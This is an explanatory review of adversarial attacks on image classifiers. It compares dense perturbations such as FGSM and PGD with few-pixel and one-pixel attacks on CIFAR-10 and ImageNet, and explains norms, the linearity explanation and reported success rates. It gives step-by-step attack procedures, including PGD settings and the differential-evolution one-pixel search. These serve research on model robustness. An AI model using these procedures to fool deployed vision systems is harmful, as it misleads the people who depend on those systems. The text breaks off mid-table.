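# Changing every pixel a little or one pixel a lot: dense and one-pixel attacks on image classifiers

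## What an attack may change: features, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier return a wrong label, although a person would still see the same cat or truck. The study of such attacks on deep neural networks began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and on some datasets the changes were too small for people to notice.

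Dense and one-pixel attacks are two extreme ways to change an image. A dense attack shifts all or nearly all of the numbers in the image by a small amount each, in directions that the attacker chooses together. A one-pixel attack changes the colour of a single pixel as far as the image format allows. Both fool convolutional networks (the standard type of network for images) at least some of the time. Some people have concluded that many small changes add up, others that one pixel can be enough, and others that the two attacks are ends of one scale. Comparing the attacks requires first deciding what counts as a small change, and that decision alone can determine the result.

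### An image as a list of numbers

A digital colour image holds three values at each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as the format can express). A classifier takes in all these values as one long list, and each number in the list is a feature. So one pixel of a colour image is three features. (Elsewhere in machine learning "feature" often means a pattern that a network has learned to detect, such as an edge or an ear. Here it only ever means a number in the input.)

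Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 of the images are for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 features. The binary version stores an image as a list of these features, with the 1,024 red values first, then the green, then the blue.

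The competition site Kaggle distributes a second CIFAR-10 test set of 300,000 images, which is easy to confuse with the original. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) report that many of the Kaggle images show signs of tampering, including blurring, rotation, clipping and a few random bad pixels. They attacked images from both sets, and the success rates on the two are not interchangeable.

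ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks for ImageNet commonly take in 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 features, 49 times as many as for CIFAR-10. One pixel is about a fifty-thousandth of such an input, compared with about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image.

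### What the network computes

The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) across the image. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights and adds up the products, so a high sum marks a place where the image matches the kernel's pattern. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, commonly one that sets negative sums to zero. Pooling layers often follow and shrink the result, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Later layers process the output of earlier ones in the same way, so their numbers depend on larger patches of the image. The last layer produces one number per class. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) attacks a small digit-reading network of this kind. It has 20 kernels of 5 × 5 pixels, pooling,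 50 more kernels, pooling again, a layer of 500 units that each take all of the previous layer's outputs as input, and ten outputs. Training sets the weights, and the attacks discussed here come after training and change only the image.

The last layer gives each class a number, which we call its score (many papers say "logit"). The softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. It keeps the scores in the same order, so the label is the class with the highest number both before and after the softmax.

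Suppose an image classifier has three classes and scores a photograph of a cat at 6 for cat, 4 for dog and −2 for truck. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 88% for cat, 12% for dog and nearly 0% for truck. The margin is the correct class's score minus another class's score, so it is 2 over dog and 8 over truck. An attack succeeds when it pushes either margin below zero. Dog is probably the easier target because its margin is smaller, but truck could be easier if its margin shrinks fast enough as the image changes.

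The gradient gives that rate for each feature, which is how fast a score changes when that feature changes and all others stay fixed. Training uses gradients to measure the effect of changing the weights, but an attacker needs the effect of changing the image. A CIFAR-10 network with ten classes has 30,720 such rates, one for each pairing of a feature with a class.

A network's output can respond very unevenly to changes in its inputs. Papernot and colleagues show this on a toy network with two inputs, trained to compute the logical AND. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input is close to 0, the output hardly responds. This helps an attacker who is already near the steep part, but a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one point, so a gradient measured on the flat part of this network would not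 reveal the jump further along. A dense attack that moves each feature by 8 out of 255 keeps every feature fairly close to its starting value. Changing a pixel from black to white moves it much further, so the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the effect of that change.

### What the attacker wants, knows and counts as success

A targeted attack aims for one specific wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) consider untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, because an attacker can run a targeted attack once for each wrong class and keep the easiest result.

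Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey by Yuan, He and colleagues, sets out the usual terms. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker, like an ordinary user, sees only the output, either a label or a set of probabilities. The most important difference for dense and one-pixel attacks is that only a white-box attack can compute gradients. The best-known dense attack, the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step given by the signs of the gradient. The one-pixel search designed by Su and colleagues tries out positions and colours and needs only the probabilities.

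Dense attacks are usually white-box and one-pixel attacks black-box, but neither pairing is necessary. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker without access to the weights can train a substitute network, attack it with gradients and use the altered image against the real target. Yuan and colleagues describe estimating the gradient instead, by moving each feature slightly up and down and comparing the outputs. This takes two queries per feature, or 6,144 for one full estimate on a CIFAR-10 image. When a white-box dense attack beats a black-box one-pixel attack, part of the advantage may come from what the attacker knew about the model.

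The success rate is the share of attacked images whose label the attack changes within its budget, the limit on how much it may alter the image. This rate depends a good deal on how successes are counted. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine worked. If two of the nine attacks on an image work, its targeted success rate is 22% and its untargeted rate is 100%.

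The choice of images also matters. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack that may pick the easiest wrong class doesn't need to change anything in the other 20% of images. Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, but they used all images from the Kaggle set, including ones that the network had got wrong.

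### Three meanings of "single-feature attack"

Taken literally, a single-feature attack changes only one feature, such as the red value of one pixel but not its green or blue value. Researchers who work on colour images have had little interest in this case. Carlini and Wagner do not think it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour plane but not another, and they count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs.

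The phrase can also mean a one-pixel attack, in which up to three features change. The difference is easy to miss in the literature's notation. Each candidate in Su and colleagues' search consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. But they write an image as a list with one number per pixel and allow one entry to change, as if only one feature changed. In grey-scale images, such as the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, each pixel has only one value, so the two meanings coincide.

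Greedy attacks change one feature at a time and keep each change. The general algorithm of Papernot and colleagues computes the gradients, ranks the features by how much they would help the target class and hurt the others, and changes the top one by a fixed amount. It repeats this on the altered image until the network gives the target label or the perturbation reaches a limit. The version for digits changes two features per step, because very few single pixels met the selection rule. Over all its steps, it changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 features, or about 32, so the result is not evidence that changing one feature is enough. The attack belongs with the few-pixel attacks, which change a small number of pixels and leave the rest untouched.

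### Four ways to measure a change

A perturbation is the list of changes that an attack adds to an image's features. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 entries, and in a one-pixel attack at least 3,069 of them are zero. The altered image must still be valid, so a feature with a value of 250 can increase by at most 5.

Some budget is necessary, because an attacker with no limit could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog and claim success. Researchers set the budget with a norm, a rule that turns the whole list of changes into one number for its size. The common ones come from a single formula. For changes δ₁, δ₂, … δₙ and a chosen number p, the p-norm is

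(|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Lp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 (L1) and the ordinary straight-line length when p = 2 (L2). As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the size of the largest single change (L∞). L0 is the number of nonzero entries. It is not strictly a norm, but it is usually listed with the others.

The table applies all four to two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, with feature values on a scale from 0 to 255. The first changes a single pixel as much as possible, for example from pure black to pure white. The second changes every feature by 8, up or down, which is about 3% of the range.

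| Measure | One pixel, black to white | Every feature changed by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, features changed | 3 | 3,072 |
| L0, pixels changed | 1 | 1,024 |
| L1, sum of absolute changes | 765 | 24,576 |
| L2, straight-line length | 441.7 | 443.4 |
| L∞, largest single change | 255 | 8 |

The two perturbations differ by less than half a percent in L2. They differ widely in every other measure, and which one is larger depends on the measure. The dense change is 32 times larger in L1, while the one-pixel change is 32 times larger in L∞. Their L2 lengths are close because L2 squares each change. One change of 255 adds as much to the sum of squares as 1,016 changes of 8, so three large changes add about as much as three thousand small ones.

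The choice of norm can therefore determine which perturbation is allowed, regardless of the network. An L∞ budget of 8 allows the dense change but not the black-to-white pixel, while an L0 budget of one pixel does the reverse. An L1 budget of 765 rules out changing every feature, because even changes of 1, the smallest the format permits, add up to 3,072. An L2 budget of about 444 is the only one of these four that allows both perturbations. L2 distance may still not match what people notice. Carlini and Wagner, who built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, decline to say which norm is best because none perfectly measures how similar two images look.

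The budgets used in practice mostly allow one kind of attack and exclude the other. Su and colleagues describe their limit as the opposite of the usual one. Earlier attacks typically changed all pixels under a cap on the total strength, while theirs caps the number of pixels but not the strength. The two kinds of budget also allow very different numbers of candidate images. One pixel of a CIFAR-10 image can take about 16.8 million colours in 1,024 positions, which makes roughly 17 billion candidates. An L∞ budget of 8 allows up to 17 values for each of 3,072 features, which makes a number of candidates about 3,780 digits long.

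The two attacks also tie in L2 only on small images. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, changing every feature by 8 gives an L2 length of about 3,104, seven times that of the largest one-pixel change, which is still 441.7. A dense attack could change each feature by only about 1.1 to match the single pixel's L2 length.

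## The case that many small changes add up

Each change in a dense attack is so small that it should have little effect on its own. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, argues that thousands of such changes can still change a classifier's label if each one goes in the right direction, and that networks are vulnerable to this because they are too linear. Most earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which might leave small pockets of odd behaviour scattered among the ordinary images.

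### Accumulation in a linear score

The simplest classifier gives each class a linear score. It multiplies every feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products. With features x₁, x₂, … xₙ and weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an attacker adds δ₁ to the first feature, δ₂ to the second and so on, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ, whatever the original image was. Under an L∞ budget of ε, each δ can be anything from −ε to ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker picks +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. Every product is then positive, and the score rises by

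ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Flipping all the signs lowers the score by the same amount. If the weights have an average size of m and the image has n features, the score changes by ε × m × n. The effect is therefore proportional to the number of features, but changing more features does not use up more of an L∞ budget.

The same holds for margins, because the difference between two linear scores is also a linear score, with weights equal to the differences between the two scores' weights.

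A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. Suppose an attacker can change each one by up to 8, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Each feature can move the score by only 0.008, but if every change has the sign that matches its weight, the total is 24.6. If the attacker instead changes every feature by 8 and chooses each sign at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.44 (the standard deviation, which is 0.008 times the square root of 3,072). Matching the signs therefore makes the effect larger by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. Both perturbations are the same size in L0, L1, L2 and L∞, so the harmful one can't be distinguished from the nearly harmless one by any of these norms.

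If the margin is 2, random signs will almost never erase it, because that would take a deviation four and a half times the typical size. Matched signs would erase it with a change of 0.65 per feature, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. I think this is the strongest part of the argument, if one accepts that the score is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that image files discard detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should give the same label to two images that differ by less than that, but a linear classifier with enough features of similar weight can give them different labels.

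Coordinating the signs of the changes helps most when all the weights are equal. The gain over random signs is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a CIFAR-10 image with weights drawn from a bell curve, the gain is about 44. If one weight is far larger than all the others, the gain falls towards 1, and changing that one feature does nearly as much as changing them all. The argument therefore holds only if influence is spread over many features. When it is spread evenly, as in the example, turning one pixel from black to white moves the score by at most 0.765.

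### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Close to a given image, a network's score is approximately a weighted sum of the features, with the gradient at that image as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this approximation to hold some way beyond the image, because designers choose almost linear components, which make networks easier to train. For instance, the common function that sets negative sums to zero is a straight line on either side of zero.

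The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the linear recipe to this approximation. It uses the loss that the network was trained to reduce, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network gives the class "cat" a probability of 88% for a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.13. At 1%, the loss would be 4.6.

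The attacker runs the image through the network once and computes the cost for the correct label. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to get gradients for the weights, then gives the gradient of the cost for every feature in one backward pass. The attacker throws away the sizes of these 3,072 numbers, keeps their signs, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

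Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the cost, and ∇ₓ J the list of gradients. With ε = 8, features with gradients of 0.02 and 0.0003 both go up by 8, and a feature with a gradient of −0.0003 goes down by 8. The attacker can ignore the sizes of the gradients because an L∞ budget limits each feature separately, so changing one feature by less than 8 doesn't allow a larger change to another. The attacker then resets any value below 0 or above 255 to the nearest valid one.

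For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

On all ten digits, with the same ε, the attack caused error rates of 99.9% in a linear classifier followed by a softmax and 89.4% in a maxout network (a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums). The maxout network gave its wrong labels an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the attacked images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

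These rates date from 2014 and used different budgets from those common now. The MNIST budget, ε = 0.25, is a quarter of the pixel range, or about 64 out of 255. The 2014 paper justifies this size on the ground that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget, ε = 0.1, applied to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not convert directly into steps out of 255. Undefended networks do even worse against newer attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls from 94.78% on clean images to 0% under a set of strong attacks with an L∞ budget of 8 out of 255.

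A high error rate alone doesn't establish that linearity is the cause, but the 2014 paper has better evidence. As ε varied along the FGSM direction from one image of a 4, the scores of the ten classes changed along a few straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. If the errors lay in isolated pockets, the wrong labels would have come and gone. When a deep maxout network and the shallow linear classifier both mislabelled an image made to fool the maxout network, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored template, gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in just 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. The deep network's mistakes therefore resembled those of a linear model, though far from perfectly.

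Training on random noise did little to protect the maxout network against FGSM, as the cancellation argument suggests. Adding a random +ε or −ε to each pixel of the training images lowered the network's error rate under FGSM only from 89.4% to 86.2%. Training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM trusts a single gradient for the whole journey. An attacker can instead take a short step, compute a new gradient at the altered image, and go on from there. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. A version with a random starting point became the standard dense attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. They call it projected gradient descent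 (PGD). With their CIFAR-10 settings, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, it goes as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to each feature of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost at the current image.
3. Move every feature by 2, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result onto the budget: bring any feature that is more than 8 away from its original value back to a distance of 8.
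5. Clip every feature to the valid range of 0 to 255.
6. Return to step 2, until the planned number of steps is done.

Projection means moving to the nearest point that the budget allows. This is easy for L∞ because each feature has its own independent interval. For example, a feature that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Norms such as L1 and L2 need a different projection because the features share one budget.

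Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps when training on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps in their hardest test. Seven steps of 2 can move a feature by 14, which is more than the limit of 8. The extra distance lets the attack reverse a feature's change if the best direction changes along the way. Kurakin and colleagues started from the unaltered image and moved each feature by 1 per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps when the limit ε is 8.

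PGD repeats its gradient step, but it is still a dense attack with the same L∞ budget as FGSM. The extra steps help it find a better combination of pixel changes within that budget.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets they tried, starting at 2 out of 255. Raising the budget to 32 made little further difference. Accuracy approached zero only near 128, where people could not recognise the images either. An iterated attack that aimed for the class with the lowest predicted probability did much more damage at small budgets, causing errors on most images.

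### The objection that networks are not linear

The flat stretch between 2 and 32 is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the linear explanation. In a linear classifier, a step of 32 moves the margin sixteen times as far as a step of 2, so it should change many more labels. It didn't, which suggests that the score changes nonlinearly as the step grows, and that the signs computed at the original image are no longer the right ones farther away from it.

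Mądry and colleagues examined this bending more directly. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The runs ended at many maxima that were far apart, with lower loss between them. With a linear score, every run should have ended at the same perturbation, apart from ties, because only one is best in an L∞ budget. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, and the perturbations matched that gradient less closely as the budget grew.

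Training can also make a network nonlinear in exactly the direction of the attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large ε, the networks learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD. *SORA* (2026) reports that the accuracy of such a network rises and falls sharply as the length of the FGSM step varies, and that at the length used in training it can exceed the accuracy on clean images. On a linear classifier, a longer step in the harmful direction never improves accuracy.

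The reply is that small changes can add up as long as the score is roughly linear over one short step, even if it is not linear across the whole budget. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step of 1 or 2 out of 255. Within each step, the small effects of thousands of features add up as they do in the linear example, and the gains from successive steps accumulate too. On this reading, the success of iterated attacks supports the idea behind FGSM, though it counts against the method itself.

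I think the reply mostly works, for small budgets at least. Mądry and colleagues themselves found that with a small ε the cost is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to where PGD does. Even at a budget of 8, one step did most of the damage to the CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on PGD images. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. The single step thus accounts for three quarters of the total loss. (Training against PGD may itself have made this network smoother, so an ordinary network need not show the same proportion.)

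Theoretical work also supports the linearity explanation. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is usually enough for such networks, because most of them behave almost linearly over vast regions of the input space. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this kind of proof to networks with more layers. Both papers study networks with random weights, so their results suggest that linear behaviour is the default before training but don't explain how a trained convolutional network behaves.

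The first gradient alone can't be relied on to give the best perturbation. The reply also doesn't apply to attacks that change a few features by a large amount.

### Do more features make the attack easier?

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) predicts from the linear view that all linear classifiers should be vulnerable, and that they should become more vulnerable as inputs gain more features. The second prediction has led to more argument.

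In the formula ε × m × n, the effect grows in proportion to n only if the average weight m stays the same. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that it usually doesn't. Before training, practitioners draw random weights whose typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, which keeps the sums from growing or shrinking too much from layer to layer. An attack's effect on the score should then grow in proportion to the square root of n.

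In the worked example, an ImageNet input has 49 times as many features, so the weights should be 7 times smaller. With this correction and ε = 8, an attacker who matches the signs of the changes to those of the weights moves the score by 172 instead of 24.6, a sevenfold increase. Noise with random signs still moves it by about 0.44.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for a wide class of networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof applies to networks before training and does not cover residual networks, a common type in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layer.

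To test whether the rule still holds after training, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. They trained a separate convolutional network for each size, with the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure. Accuracy on clean images didn't depend on image size. The sum of the absolute gradients grew in proportion to the square root of the number of features, as the rule predicts, and vulnerability to PGD grew with it. PGD training weakened the effect, and enough PGD training removed it, at about the point where accuracy on clean images began to fall.

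This experiment is clean but artificial. An enlarged image contains nothing that the small one lacked, but the attacker can now change 64 copies of a pixel independently. The budget was also only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. A repeat of the experiment used real photographs, about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 merged classes, shrunk from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability depended on size in essentially the same way. This time, though, PGD training on the full-size images gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than PGD training on shrunken ones, so the extra detail helped the classifier.

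Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each on one size. The tasks were recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which of ten AI generators had made a picture. For every network, they measured the distortion (the average squared change per feature) that PGD needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the distortion needed fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures as the side length rose from 64 to 400 pixels.

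If the square-root rule held exactly and margins stayed the same, the required change per feature would fall by a factor of 6.25 between those sizes, and the distortion, which is a squared measure, would fall by a factor of about 39. The distortion fell by less than that for the most robust networks, which fits the finding that robust training weakens the effect. For the undefended convolutional networks, it fell by factors from about 8 to about 130 on the food and generated pictures. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable for networks trained at different sizes, but the square-root rule is at best a rough guide to its strength.

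*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that robustness simply falls as images get larger. Its experiments show that general trend, but robustness also got worse for very small images under every attack except Carlini and Wagner's. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that adversarially trained networks were most robust on test images of 256 or 288 pixels per side, larger than those used in training. This comparison is different because it varies the image size for a network that is already trained. Larger images also improved accuracy without any attack, but with larger attack budgets, the attack's added strength at high resolution outweighed that improvement.

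*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) refines the argument in a way that would explain the pixel-copying experiment. It argues that vulnerability depends on the gap between the number of features and the much smaller number of ways the images vary. In a test with ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, raising the resolution left that smaller number unchanged and made the classifier more vulnerable.

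Researchers still dispute the cause. One proposed cause is high-dimensional geometry. Several theorems show that if the images of each class are spread smoothly through the space of possible inputs, most of them must lie close to a border between classes, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the premise on images of up to 96 pixels per side and found that real classes occupy a tiny part of the space, which shrinks further as resolution rises. With their estimates, the best known of these theorems gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already argued that the data are not responsible, because a sharper picture should be easier to classify.

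Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation based on the network instead. They studied the set of inputs that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, most of which look like noise to a person. By one measure, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of the class. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. But a linear classifier's classes also extend in every input dimension, so the finding is compatible with accumulation and may partly describe the same effect in different terms. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* notes that the older geometric theorems explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why one gradient step is enough to find them, and closeness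 alone leaves the same gap.

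## The case that one pixel can be enough

If all features have about the same influence on a score, as in the linear example from the accumulation argument, a single pixel hardly matters. But training can give some pixels more influence than others, and from 2015 on several groups searched for the few that matter most in a given image. By 2017 one group could make a classifier mislabel some images by changing a single pixel.

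### Ranking pixels by their effect

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss, which gives one number per feature. The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues uses the gradient of each class's output separately. The attacker picks a target class and uses these gradients to work out how useful it would be to brighten each pixel.

A useful pixel must do two things as it gets brighter: raise the target's output and lower the outputs of the other classes taken together. Let a be the rate for the target class and b the sum of the rates for all the others. The pixel's value in the map is then

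0 if a < 0 or b > 0, and otherwise a × |b|

A pixel with a = 3 and b = −2 gets a value of 6, while one with a = 10 and b = 0.1 gets 0, even though brightening it strongly raises the target's score. A second map with the signs reversed ranks the pixels for darkening.

The version for digits considers pixels in pairs, so that one can make up for a small flaw in the other. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has rates of 5 and 0.1 and another has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel alone gets a value of zero, but their rates add up to 4.5 and −5.9, which gives the pair a value of 26.55. The attack takes the pair with the highest value, makes both pixels as bright as possible, and computes a new map for the altered image.

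These near misses can occur only if the attack uses the scores from before the softmax, which Yuan and colleagues report it did. Probabilities always add up to 1, so any gain for the target class is matched by an equal total loss across the other classes. With probabilities, b would equal −a for every pixel, and a pixel would pass both conditions or neither.

The attack produced the chosen wrong digit in 97.10% of cases. Each altered digit took less than a second to make, yet Yuan and colleagues call the method very slow. Image size probably explains the difference. A digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels to compare at each step, while a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs of features and a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 11 billion.

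### Critical pixels and greedy local search

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) tested whether changing one pixel could be enough, without using gradients. They call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network mislabel the image. To test a pixel, they set each of its colour values to p or −p, for a fixed number p, keeping the original sign (preprocessing had made some values negative). They tested randomly chosen pixels in 1,000 test images from each of four datasets, counting only images that the network had labelled correctly. With p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 images were critical.

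That number is weak evidence about real images, because a large p can push a pixel outside the range of valid values, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge. Even in a linear classifier, an attacker who can raise one feature without limit can overcome any margin. Their examples with p = 1 are stronger evidence. After this much milder change to one pixel, the network classified an automobile as a truck and a cat as a dog.

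Critical pixels were rarer in MNIST, where most pixels belong to the empty background, and in STL-10, where the photographs are 96 pixels per side and one pixel probably matters less. For ImageNet, the experiment changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the input, instead of single pixels.

They then designed a greedy search that keeps every pixel value valid by spreading the change over more pixels. It starts with a random tenth of the image's pixels, changes each one on a trial copy, and records the network's probability for the correct class. It then permanently changes the five pixels that lower this probability most. (The published pseudocode sorts the pixels in the opposite order, which would select the five least useful, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) In the next round, the search tries only pixels in squares about ten pixels wide around those five. It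 stops when the label is wrong or after 150 rounds, so it can change at most 750 pixels.

The permanent change multiplies each colour value by 1.5. If the result leaves the valid range, it wraps round to the other end. For example, on a scale from −1 to 1, a value of 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps to −0.8, so a bright value turns dark.

On CIFAR-10, this search changed an average of about 33 of each image's 1,024 pixels for one network and 30 for another, raising their error rates to 97.89% and 97.98%. Those rates cover the whole test set, including images the networks misclassified before the attack, which made up 16.54% for the first network. If all of those stayed misclassified, the attack succeeded on about 97.5% of the rest. On ImageNet, the search changed around half a percent of the pixels or less and raised error rates from 46–59% to 72–94%.

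The search also found many of the pixels that a gradient would have identified. On ImageNet, more than 23% of the pixels it changed were among the tenth with the largest gradients, compared with the 10% expected by chance. But it still relies on the combined effect of its changes to produce the wrong label, adding five more each round.

### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues removed the accumulation over pixels altogether. They cite Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's paper as the only earlier work that mentions using a one-pixel change to alter a label, and they criticise it for not measuring how well this works. (It does plot success rates for single pixels, but for changes that could leave the valid range.)

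With about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image, trying them all is impractical. Su and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of guesses and combines them to make better ones. For a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random. Each consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values.
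2. For each candidate (the parent), make one new candidate (the child) from three randomly chosen members of the population. Start with the first of the three and add half the difference between the second and the third.
3. Apply each child's change to the original image and run the network on the result.
4. Keep the child if it gives the target class a higher probability than its own parent does, and otherwise keep the parent.
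5. Return to step 2, for up to 100 generations, or stop early if the target class's probability exceeds 50%.

Suppose the three chosen candidates have red values of 120, 200 and 140. The child's red value is 120 + 0.5 × (200 − 140) = 150. The method computes the other four numbers, including the position, the same way. In the first generations the candidates are far apart, so the differences are large and the children land in new places. As the population gathers around a few good solutions, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Each child competes only with its own parent, which keeps the first good candidate from taking over the population.

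The formula printed by Su and colleagues has a plus sign where step 2 subtracts. This is almost certainly a misprint. Standard differential evolution uses the difference, and *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023), which reuses the attack, has a minus sign. With the plus sign, the search could never settle on a pixel, because if all the candidates were in column 16, every child would be in column 32.

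The first step favours strong colours because the initial colour values come from a bell curve centred on 128 with a standard deviation of 127. Nearly a third of them therefore fall below 0 or above 255. If the program clips these to the valid range, as seems likely, the search starts with many values at the extremes.

Over 100 generations, the attack tries about 40,000 candidates, or one in every 430,000 possible changes. It needs the network's probabilities to tell which of two failed candidates came closer to succeeding, because the label alone doesn't show this.

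### What the success rates measured

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The paper appeared in 2017 and all three networks are older types, so the results are historical. In the table, "any wrong label" means an untargeted success, and "a chosen wrong label" means a targeted one.

| Images and attack | All convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
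| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle set, any wrong label | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle set, a chosen wrong label | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Original test set, any wrong label | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original test set, a chosen wrong label | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Kaggle set, any wrong label, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

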